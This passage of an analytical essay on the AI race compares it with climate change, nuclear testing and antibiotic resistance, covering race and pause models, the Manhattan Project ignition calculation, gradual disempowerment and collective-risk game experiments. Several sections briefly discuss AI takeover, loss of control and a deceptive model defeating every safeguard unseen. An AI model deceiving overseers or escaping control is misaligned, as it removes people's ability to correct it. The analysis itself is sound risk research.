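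*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the same economists, considers firms that keep new models hidden until release. The longer a model stays hidden, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, which makes a slow pace harder to maintain. Secrecy about how capable a firm's models are may calm a race, but secrecy about whether the firm is holding back usually makes the race harder to stop. Inspectors would have trouble revealing one without the other.

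### More companies in the race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety. If there are enough firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

Dziuda's explanation in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* is that firms race "because other firms are racing". This is Tan's cancellation effect with many firms instead of two players.

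Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if there are few firms, because they put some of the extra resources into safety, but more dangerous if there are many. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with few competitors.

In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe also rises with more developers, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four or five.

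The two models differ on what one cautious company can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down if a company credibly commits to moving slowly. In Gan's main scenario, a small slowdown by one developer doesn't change its rivals' speed, and a large one makes them slow down only part of the way. With a smaller prize, rivals would respond to a small slowdown by speeding up.

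### Does the winner take all?

In a winner-take-all contest, the first to finish gets nearly all the benefit and the others get little or nothing. The main reason to expect this of AI is that AI can help build better AI. In Gan's scenario, research speeds up tenfold for the same computing power over the course of the takeoff. A developer needs about 15 months to get halfway and only three more to finish, so a rival three months behind would be halfway when the leader finished. Early in the takeoff, a three-month lead would hardly matter.

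*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes what a state might do with such a lead. The state might find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defense that nothing could get through. Either would leave the rival without a nuclear deterrent. An economic lead could also last if the winner's AI kept inventing things faster than anyone could copy them.

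Rendall and colleagues also report reasons for doubt. The political scientist James Fearon thinks rivals could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other analysts expect spies to erase any lead. A trained model is a set of numbers, so a rival that stole a copy would not have to repeat the research. Being first is not always enough either. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it did not turn this into lasting control over the Soviet Union.

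Most of the leads that outsiders can measure today are months long. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. By August, OpenAI had similar concerns about Astra. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are also some months behind the strongest models on sale. A company that can wait may soon get a similar model without paying the leader.

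Even a very rich company doesn't catch up automatically. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 on its Intelligence Index and Meta's Muse Wonder at 44. The index doesn't measure how many months Meta would need to close the gap. It also covers only released models, and the leading developers have stronger ones they haven't released.

A lead in capability may be worth less than it seems if customers are slow to use new models. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations. If a developer is six months ahead but a hospital needs two years to change how its doctors work, rivals will have a similar model long before the hospital is ready. This argument is weaker for uses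 that depend on few people outside the company, such as cyberattacks or the company's own AI research. Kapoor and colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it ends in superintelligence.

For now, AI is not a winner-take-all contest, since several companies sell strong models and customers can switch between them. The short leads of 2026 are weaker evidence of what would happen if AI did nearly all AI research. A lead of a few months could then grow, or a rival could erase it in a day through theft.

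### The cost of being overtaken

If the prize is decisive, coming second could be terrible. Rendall and colleagues use this as an argument against starting an AI race, and they name three dangers of such a race: being overtaken, war and loss of control. Some people instead take the danger of coming second as a reason to race.

At most one side can win, and it may not be the United States. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is clearly racing to superintelligence yet, but they warn that China may feel forced to race if it believes the United States is racing. Suppose the United States has a 90% chance of reaching superintelligence first if China is not trying, and a 70% chance if both race. By provoking a race, the United States would triple its chance of coming second, from 10% to 30%.

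They point out that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that China does not talk publicly like a country trying to win. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a secret Chinese program would look much the same from outside.

Fear of being overtaken could also lead to a preventive attack, as Katzke and Futerman warned. Rendall and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. But the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and it might do so again if a rival's AI were improving very fast. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which is already a possible cause of war.

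Officials who dread defeat may also accept more risk of losing control of their own AI. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control rather than fall behind. The three compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". People who really believed the slogan would have an enmity above 1, which Armstrong's model does not allow.

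Aschenbrenner argued for racing partly because a country with a healthy lead could use some of it to work on safety. Armstrong's formula partly supports him. If A doubled its lead over B from 0.3 to 0.6 while enmity stayed at 0.6, A's safety would rise from 0.5 to 1. But if racing harder also made B more afraid of losing and raised enmity to 1, A's safety would rise only to 0.6. And if B responded by catching up, A would end up less safe than before. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on a government that wants to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of this in the Trump administration.

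### When people wrongly believe in the prize

Even a false belief that losing would be disastrous can cause a dangerous race. Suppose A leads B by 0.3, and A's victory would harm B so little that B's enmity should be 0.3. If B knew this, A could take every precaution and still win. If B wrongly thinks it would lose everything, its enmity is 1, and A's safety falls to 0.3.

The chance of disaster is then 70%, even if only B is misinformed. Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but in the two-team example only B's enmity matters, because A has to keep B from overtaking it.

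States have raced because of false beliefs before. In the late 1950s, Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. In 1961, the Americans learned that the Soviet Union had only four, when the United States had 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the United States kept building and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. Albert Einstein, who had encouraged the United States to study atomic weapons, said in 1947 that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

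People can misjudge the prize as well as a rival's progress, and leaders have made large claims about it. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that the contest with China is not a race and is not worth running.

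Some of the people who promote the idea of a race also benefit from it. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, which can cite Chinese competition as a reason to avoid regulation. They compare the industry with earlier groups that exaggerated foreign threats to get the policies they wanted. A motive to exaggerate does not prove the threat is false, but it is a reason to look for evidence from people with less at stake.

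As with disagreement about the danger, one government's doubts about the prize will not stop the race if that government thinks its rival believes in the prize. If Chinese leaders think the United States expects to dominate the world with superintelligence, they may fear how the United States would behave after winning, whatever they themselves think of the technology.

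## One failure instead of gradual damage

Carbon dioxide, fallout and antibiotic overuse mostly cause harm that accumulates, whereas a single loss of control over AI could be permanent. Leaders who overestimate a rival can discover their mistake, as the Americans did about Soviet missiles in 1961, but a developer that underestimates the danger of its own AI may never get that chance.

A policy that is certain to kill 1% of the world's people and a policy with a 1% chance of killing everyone both kill 80 million people on average. If 1% die, the survivors can change the policy and punish whoever chose it. With the policy that risks killing everyone, either nothing happens and people may well take the same risk again, or nobody is left. Extinction would also rule out all later generations, a loss that isn't counted in the average.

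### Small chances that add up

If three developers each run an independent 10% risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance that all three avoid one is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The chance of catastrophe is about 27%, although each developer can truthfully put its own risk at 10%. The third developer adds 8.1 percentage points, because its failure matters only if the first two have avoided catastrophe.

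This sum assumes the risks are independent. If all three developers used the same safety method, and the method had a 10% chance of being flawed, they would succeed or fail together and the total risk would stay at 10%. Real developers are probably somewhere in between, since they use similar methods but also make their own mistakes.

Risk also adds up over time. A hazard rate is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. At 1% a year, the chance of avoiding disaster for 50 years is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, which leaves a 39% chance of disaster. Over a century, that chance rises to about 63%. At any constant rate above zero, disaster becomes almost certain given enough time. But if the rate started at 1% and fell by a tenth each year, the total chance of disaster would never reach 10%. Over a long enough period, a hazard that falls this quickly is therefore safer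 than a lower one that stays constant.

### What people lose when harm is not gradual

The first difference is that gradual damage provides feedback. Scientists in St. Louis could measure strontium in children's teeth, and Chinese hospitals could see a resistance gene become rarer within a month of the colistin ban. A chance of disaster leaves no such trace until the disaster happens. Suppose people think the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%. Ten years without a disaster should lower their confidence in the higher figure only from 50% to 48%, because ten quiet years are likely either way. Over a century, though, the higher risk means a 63% chance of disaster and the lower one only 10%. The record of past years is even less informative when the disaster is extinction, because anyone alive to examine it will find that no extinction has occurred.

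Responsibility is also harder to assign when the harm would come from a single failure. Nobody can trace a cancer to a particular nuclear test, but governments can count the megatons each country exploded. An AI developer that takes a 10% risk of failure and gets lucky, however, has the same safety record as one that took no risk. Investors may even reward the risk-taker for being faster.

Victims of gradual harm can sometimes get compensation. In 1955, the United States paid Japan $2 million for the damage from Castle Bravo, the hydrogen bomb test that contaminated the *Lucky Dragon*. After a global catastrophe, there might be no court to order a payment and nobody to receive it.

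Castle Bravo's designers also got a second attempt. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that lithium-7, which they had left out of their calculations, contributed more energy than the form of lithium they were counting on. The mistake was a disaster for people downwind, but the designers learned from it, and lithium-7 became the main ingredient of later American hydrogen bombs.

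### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

Twelve years before Castle Bravo, some of the same scientists worried about a mistake that would have left no chance to try again. In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists led by Robert Oppenheimer met in Berkeley, California, to work out whether an atomic bomb could set off fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Edward Teller asked whether the heat could also set off fusion in the air.

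Most of the air is nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy if they collide hard enough. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to fuse more nuclei, the reaction could spread around the planet. Hydrogen in the oceans raised a similar worry.

Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to travel to Michigan to see his superior, Arthur Compton, who was on vacation there. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates the visit to July 1943, but Ord and Hans Bethe, who was in the Berkeley group, place the scare in 1942. Compton's remark about preferring Nazi slavery to the end of mankind comes from his account of this meeting.

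Bethe, a leading authority on fusion, checked the idea. In a 1991 interview with Horgan, reported in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and said that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. Teller's first estimate had used assumptions that made ignition look much easier than it was.

Teller later had another physicist, Emil Konopinski, study the problem in more detail. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report, LA-602, dated August 1946, a year after the first atomic explosion. The calculation had three main steps:

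1. Estimate how fast fusion could heat the air, assuming that nitrogen nuclei fuse very readily and release as much energy as possible each time.
2. Estimate how fast the hot air would lose energy. Electrons turn the heat into radiation, most of which escapes because air is transparent to it.
3. Compare the two rates at every temperature.

The energy losses were always larger than the gains, but at about 100 billion degrees, where the margin was narrowest, they were only 1.6 times as large. A bomb would have had to burn roughly a million kilograms of nuclear fuel to heat enough air to that temperature, and the first bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. Electrons in that much hot air would also lose energy in another way, which would widen the margin.

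The three physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They also admitted that their argument was complex, that it lacked a good experimental basis, and that the air might conceivably burn in some way they had not considered. They called further work "highly desirable".

### Compton's limit and who decided

The best-known and least reliable number in the story comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who wrote that Compton would let the project continue only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. Horgan gives Buck's figure as one in three million, which is nine times stricter. Bethe said Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there had never been any such probability, because ignition was "simply impossible". Nautilus questions how much of Buck's interview with Compton took place, since many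 of his quotes in it repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word.

Bethe told Horgan that Compton never saw Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones. If Compton did set a limit, he may not have seen the work that was supposed to meet it.

Bethe was right that the bomb would not ignite the air, but a person could still have doubted him in 1945. Suppose there was a 1% chance of a serious mistake in his argument, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the bomb would ignite the air if he had made one. The total risk would be 10 in a million, more than three times Buck's version of the limit. When a calculation gives a tiny risk, most of the danger may come from the chance that the calculation is wrong.

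Ord thinks the chance of a major error should have been below 1% and doubts that it was, because the scientists later got Castle Bravo wrong after working on the problem for much longer. The comparison is a little harsh because Castle Bravo's designers were trying to predict the yield accurately, while the physicists who studied the air exaggerated the danger at each step. But exaggerating known dangers does not protect against one that nobody has thought of.

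A few scientists and their superiors made the decision for more than two billion people. Wartime secrecy kept outsiders from reviewing the calculations, and LA-602 stayed classified until 1973. The scientists also wanted the bomb for their country, which gave them a motive to find it safe. Ord suggests that, even without telling the public, they could have assigned one team to argue against going ahead and another to study the problem independently.

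Germany faced a similar question. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, wrote that he had asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether scientists could be certain of controlling a fission chain reaction, but got no final answer. American caution could not have protected the world from a reckless German test. But Germany never came close to testing a bomb, mainly because its scientists doubted they could finish one in time to affect the war.

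Before testing the first atomic bomb, the Manhattan Project's physicists calculated whether it could ignite the atmosphere, which would have killed them along with everyone else. They could answer that question with physics because they knew the main ways hot air gains and loses energy. According to PC Gamer, the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students want AI companies to make a similar calculation of the chance that an advanced system would escape human control.

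AI has no comparable equations. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists experts' guesses at the chance of an AI catastrophe. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, calls any figure a wild guess and considers such a catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some experts mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control. Because the estimates differ so much, a developer could meet almost any limit on risk by choosing which expert's estimate to use.

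### When a pause lowers the danger

The ignition scare concerned a single event, the first explosion. The danger from AI may instead last for as long as the strongest systems are ahead of people's ability to control them. Fudenberg and Koh model this kind of danger in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

Each of two firms chooses how fast to improve its AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety, meaning alignment research and society's preparedness, improves at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's AI is at or below the level that safety can handle. Above that level, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

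Suppose *g* = 0.5, so that safety improves half as fast as AI can. A firm that races for a year will be half a year's progress ahead of safety. If both firms then pause for a year, safety catches up and the hazard falls to zero. Stopping carbon dioxide emissions, by contrast, does not reverse the warming that has already occurred.

The model needs four more symbols:

- *α* is the rate at which a firm's profits grow when it improves its own AI at full speed.
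- *β* is the rate at which its profits shrink when its rival does the same. It is smaller than *α*.
- *r* is the rate at which firms discount future profits.
- *λ* is the hazard rate when AI is ahead of safety. In the simplest version, it is the same however large the gap.

If both firms race, their profits grow at the rate *α* − *β*, but they face the hazard *λ*. If both keep pace with safety, their profits grow at only *g*(*α* − *β*), but there is no hazard. Starting level with safety, and with current profits set at 1 a year, each firm's expected future profits are worth

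pacing: 1/[*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)]

racing: 1/[*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*]

Pacing together is at least as good as racing together when

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

The right-hand side is the growth the firms give up by slowing down. If *α* is 60% a year, *β* is 40% and *g* is 0.5, it equals 0.5 × 20%, or 10% a year. The table shows the results when *r* is 30%.

| Hazard per year | Value of pacing together | Value of racing together | What the firms can settle on |
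|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 6.7 | Racing only |
| 20% | 5 | 3.3 | Racing or pacing |
| 40% | 5 | 2 | Pacing, but not racing at all times |

The middle row resembles a stag hunt, so the result depends on whether the firms trust each other.

In the third region, *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, which is 30% in the example. Constant racing is then not worthwhile, even against a rival that never slows down. A firm that is slightly ahead can slow to the speed of safety and avoid the hazard until the rival catches up. Tan's cancellation effect does not apply during that time, because the leader's own AI is the source of the danger.

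In either of the last two regions, the firms may still fail to slow down if they start too far ahead of safety. At a hazard of 20%, two evenly matched firms in the example would pause only if safety could catch up within about 1.6 years. If the gap were larger, they would keep racing, because during a pause they would lose too much growth and be exposed to the hazard for too long. Delay widens the gap and so makes a pause less attractive.

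Faster safety research makes pacing easier. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 would lower the two limits from 10% and 30% to 4% and 12%. But partly reducing the danger from an AI that is ahead of safety can backfire. If a new safeguard cut the hazard from 12% to 8% while *g* stayed at 0.5, the firms would no longer have a reason to pace together. They would stop pacing, and the danger they face would rise from zero to 8% a year.

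How much hidden models hinder pacing depends on the hazard. In the example, pacing can't last at a hazard below 10%, even if the firms reveal their models quickly. At 12%, it can last only if new models become visible within about six months, and at 20% the limit is nearly three years. Above 30%, it can last however long the firms hide their models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms, such as the research organization METR, could shorten the time before new models become visible.

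The firms in this model count only their own lost profits, so real firms might be more cautious. But the firms in this model also always know how far public models are ahead of safety, and no real developer can measure that.

No one knows how much a pause would help, either. Gan bases the benefit on a judgment by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the takeoff's capability range, so each step is nine times as dangerous at the end as at the beginning. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) makes the same assumption about the danger, and in its main version a month of safety research removes 8.3% of the hazard. Compounded over a year, that would remove about 64%.

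### Whether the incidents of 2026 served as warnings

Smaller failures can restore some of the missing feedback. Suppose a catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail at once, and each fails independently one time in ten. In 1,000 risky episodes, people would see about 243 in which one safeguard failed, 27 in which two failed, and one catastrophe. They could estimate the danger from the near misses, probably before the catastrophe happened. This doesn't work if one cause can defeat all three safeguards. A model that was good at deceiving people might do that, and its record could show no earlier failures.

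OpenAI responded to its own incidents in 2026 by pausing training twice and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra once. In each case, people noticed the problem in time to act.

The heads of other companies also became more willing to talk about slowing down. Anthropic had dismissed the need in August, but in September Amodei called for the industry to slow AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. The incidents may have contributed, but they can't be the whole explanation, because in July, before the incidents at OpenAI, AI company employees had published an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown.

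So far, the incidents have changed individual companies' behavior more than the race itself. A company gives up little by supporting a joint slowdown until its rivals agree to one, and OpenAI released another strong model in November. Tan expects even a limited disaster to do little unless governments change the payoffs. The history of nuclear testing partly supports this view. Castle Bravo was a much more visible warning than anything that happened in AI in 2026, but the test ban treaty came nine years later, after the heaviest period of testing.

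### AI harm that accumulates

Some researchers think an AI catastrophe could develop gradually instead of coming as one sudden failure. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" risk, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

The disruptions include misinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and lost jobs, which many people treat as separate from the danger of extinction. A country with trusted institutions might recover from a large cyberattack within weeks. The same attack might do lasting damage if, after years of fabricated news, people believed nothing officials told them. Kasirzadeh's account combines accumulating harm (the weakening) with threshold harm (the collapse), but does not estimate where the threshold lies.

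*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence gradually, without a final shock. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well today partly because they depend on people's work. About 60% of US economic output goes to pay for labor, and consumer spending equals about 70% of output. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and so would people's influence as customers. A government that got most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

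This path resembles Hardin's pasture more than a sudden loss of control does. A company that replaces its staff with AI keeps the savings, while people's influence over the economy falls by an amount too small to notice. A company that keeps its staff may lose business to those that replace theirs. People can lose their influence this way even if no AI seizes power and no company wants that result.

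Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would manage to respond to gradual harm, even though it should give them time. Economic growth could hide the problem, because people might get richer while controlling a shrinking share of the world's resources. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. At worst, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy, leaving some unable to afford necessities.

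Global warming doesn't take away people's votes, but in gradual disempowerment the harm is that people lose the power to respond. For example, a strike achieves little if the employer no longer needs the workers. So gradual harm can also become irreversible, even when people see it coming.

The main reason for doubt is that labor's share of US output has stayed near 60% for over a century, despite repeated waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, whereas AI could eventually do nearly all mental work. This forecast may be right. If it is, a steady fall in labor's share would be one of the first signs, and it is easy to measure. *Gradual Disempowerment* offers some ideas for slowing the process but admits that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

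*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes both accounts for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. Early damage might instead lead governments to interrupt that progress.

### Tipping points in the other cases

Climate change can also involve sudden or irreversible failure. Suppose an ice sheet will begin an unstoppable collapse at some unknown level of warming between 1.5°C and 3.5°C, with every level equally likely. Each 0.1°C of warming in that range, which takes about five years of global emissions at the current rate, adds 5 percentage points to the chance of collapse.

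All four cases combine the two kinds of harm.

| | Harm that accumulates | Harm that could be sudden or hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **Greenhouse gases** | Warming from each ton | Collapse of an ice sheet or ocean current |
| **Atmospheric nuclear tests** | Radiation doses | Ignition of the air, which physicists feared and then ruled out |
| **Antibiotic overuse** | A growing share of resistant bacteria | A new resistance gene that spreads worldwide, as *mcr-1* did |
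| **AI race** | Lost influence and weaker institutions | Loss of control |

AI therefore differs from the other cases in degree, but the difference is important. An ice sheet would take centuries or longer to melt, which would give people time to move away from the coast. China was still able to ban colistin in animal feed after *mcr-1* had spread. An AI that people could no longer correct might leave them much less time, and they might not know where the threshold was until they had crossed it. Uncertainty about a threshold can also weaken cooperation, as laboratory games on climate change have shown.

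## Experiments on averting a shared disaster

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues designed the standard laboratory game about a disaster with a threshold. Six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account, and all six then see what the others gave. If the account holds at least €120 at the end, the players take home whatever they have kept. If it falls short, they may lose all of it.

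An equal share of the target was €20. Milinski's team set the chance of loss at 90%, 50% or 10%, and ten groups played at each level.

| Chance of loss | Average payoff if everyone gives €20 | Average payoff if nobody gives | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10% risk, missing the target was sensible, because reaching it cost players more than they could expect to lose by missing it. At 90%, players could expect five times as much money from cooperating as from giving nothing, yet half the groups missed the target. The game resembles a stag hunt, since a player who gives €20 wastes it if the other five give nothing.

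### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Milinski's players knew they needed €120. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, examined what happens when players know only a range. Two of the paper's five versions of the game came from an experiment they had published in 2012.

The 500 students played in groups of ten. Each could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip paid all ten players 5 cents, which represented the gradual benefit of cutting emissions. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each player lost €15. In one version the threshold was 150 chips. In the others, a computerized wheel picked it after the game from a range centered on 150.

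Suppose a group is about to buy just enough chips to be completely safe, and one player considers dropping an expensive chip. That saves €1 and gives up 5 cents, for a net gain of 95 cents. If the threshold is exactly 150, dropping the chip causes the disaster and costs the player €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, it raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which costs the player 15 cents on average. The player therefore drops the chip, and the others do the same, even though the chip was worth €2 to the ten players together, twice its price.

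In general, a player keeps the last chip only if

*X*/*R* ≥ *c* − *b*

where *X* is the player's loss in a disaster, *R* is the width of the range, *c* is the price of the chip and *b* is the 5 cents it pays back. With these numbers, *R* can be at most 15.8 chips. Within that limit, players need only coordinate. Beyond it, they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

| Threshold | Average cost to a player of dropping one chip | Average total bought | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
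|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.00 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | 117.4 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | 112.9 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down somewhere between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, as the formula predicts. With the range of 10, the six groups that were not certain to be safe still had a 30% to 80% chance of escaping disaster. With the range of 20, every group bought too few chips to have any chance.

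Players made nonbinding pledges before buying. As the range widened from zero to 100 chips, the average pledge rose slightly, from 14.7 chips to 15.8, while the average purchase fell from 15.1 to 7.7. In a questionnaire afterward, players who had faced the wider ranges said they had used their pledges mainly to get others to contribute.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss reduces cooperation much less than uncertainty about the threshold. If players know the threshold but think the loss is equally likely to be €10 or €20, withholding a needed chip still costs €15 on average, far more than the 95 cents it saves. When the threshold is uncertain, any one chip has only a small chance of deciding whether the group reaches it, so withholding that chip costs much less on average. The 2012 experiment confirmed that players cooperate about as well when only the size of the loss is uncertain as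 when nothing is.

According to the formula, however, raising the average loss from €15 to €95 would make cooperation stable even with a threshold anywhere from 100 to 200.

### Warnings in the middle of the game

A group might recover if scientists located the threshold in time. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested this with 240 people in Australia in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. As in Milinski's experiment, groups of six played ten rounds and each player started with 40 units of currency, in this case dollars. A group that fell short lost 90% of its remaining money. In round 6, some groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range of possible thresholds.

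| What the group knew about the threshold | Average total given | Groups that gave at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | $119 | 9 of 10 |
| $0–240 | $101 | 3 of 10 |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | $109 | 4 of 10 |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | $124 | 7 of 10 |

The narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. But with only ten groups of each kind, the rise from three successes to seven could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups that got the narrow warning reached the $132 needed for complete safety, although this required just $22 from each player.

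The groups without a warning did better than their three successes suggest. The threshold could fall anywhere from $0 to $240, and complete safety would have taken all their money. The best total for the group was about $107, which left a 56% chance of disaster. These groups gave $101 on average, close to that best total and far more than the $11 or so that Hurlstone and colleagues calculated purely selfish players would give. Barrett and Dannenberg's game is stronger evidence that cooperation fails, because complete safety was worth its price to the group at every threshold range they tested.

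Players in both experiments knew the odds. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) points out that, unlike real negotiators, players in most earlier work on uncertain thresholds knew the probability distribution. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, some studies find that groups do worse when the odds are unknown, while others find no significant difference.

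### Promises between rich and poor players

In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) used Milinski's game with a 50% chance of loss to study inequality. A computer set the 240 students' contributions for the first three rounds. In equal groups, every player contributed €2 a round. In unequal groups, three players contributed €4 a round, leaving them with €28 each, while the other three contributed nothing and kept €40 each. Players in half the groups could announce their intended contributions before round 4 and again after round 7.

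| | No pledges | Pledges |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal players** | 5 of 10 groups succeeded | 7 of 10 |
| **Rich and poor players** | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Even the equal groups without pledges did better than Milinski's groups at the same risk, perhaps because €36 was already in the account. From that point, reaching the target left each player with €20, while contributing nothing more left them with €17 on average.

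In the unequal groups that succeeded, the rich players made up for their head start, and by the end rich and poor players alike had given about €20 each. In the groups that failed, the rich gave €12.83 on average and the poor €18.17. The difference appeared as early as round 4, the first free choice, when rich players gave €3.17 in groups that went on to succeed and €2.06 in groups that failed. Players also judged fairness in their own favor, with 90% of the poor but only 62% of the rich agreeing that the rich should give more.

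Players in this experiment mostly kept their pledges. In the equal groups, the second round of pledges came to €29.60 per group for the last three rounds, and the groups then gave €30. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* also found that communication helps, though it did not sway committed free riders. Communication seems to work well when everyone knows the target, since each player then wants to give if the rest will. It did little for the groups that faced a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200 chips.

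### AI agents in the same game

People may one day leave such decisions to software. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) recruited 460 people to play in groups of four. Each group had a target of 80 coins and faced a 50% chance of loss if they missed it. Some people chose their contributions each round, while others programmed a simple agent beforehand and could not change it during the game.

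When players could give any whole number of coins from zero to four, 91% of the groups that played for themselves reached the target, and groups that used agents succeeded significantly less often. When the only choices were zero, two or four, groups with agents gave more than the others but were not significantly more successful. They averaged 92 coins in the first game, 12 more than they needed. Using an agent commits a player to a plan, but the player can't step in when the group is a few coins short.

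In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five language models play Milinski's game in groups of six copies of the same model. Human groups had cooperated more when the risk was higher, but four of the models gave about €20 worth of units per player at every risk above zero. Four of the five also gave at zero risk, where giving could only cost them money. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, gave 20.9 of its 40 units at zero risk. When it was told that only its own payoff mattered, it gave 0.3 units at zero risk but still about 20 at a risk of 10%.

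A group that aims to give exactly the target amount can fail because of one player. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite copies always reached the target. When Huynh and colleagues replaced one copy with Qwen3-235B, the groups reached it in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually gave its share for nine rounds and then nothing in the last. Models that habitually gave more than their share could make up for the missing contribution.

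### Races for a prize

In the experiments described so far, players could not gain by finishing first. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired about 340 people online as rival companies. The company in front when the race ended won 100 points, which the two split if they tied. In each round, each company chose Safe development, which moved it one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and earned more immediately. Races lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players did not know when theirs would end.

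A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was 10%, 60% or 90% multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. The loser faced no such risk, and one company's setback did not hurt the other.

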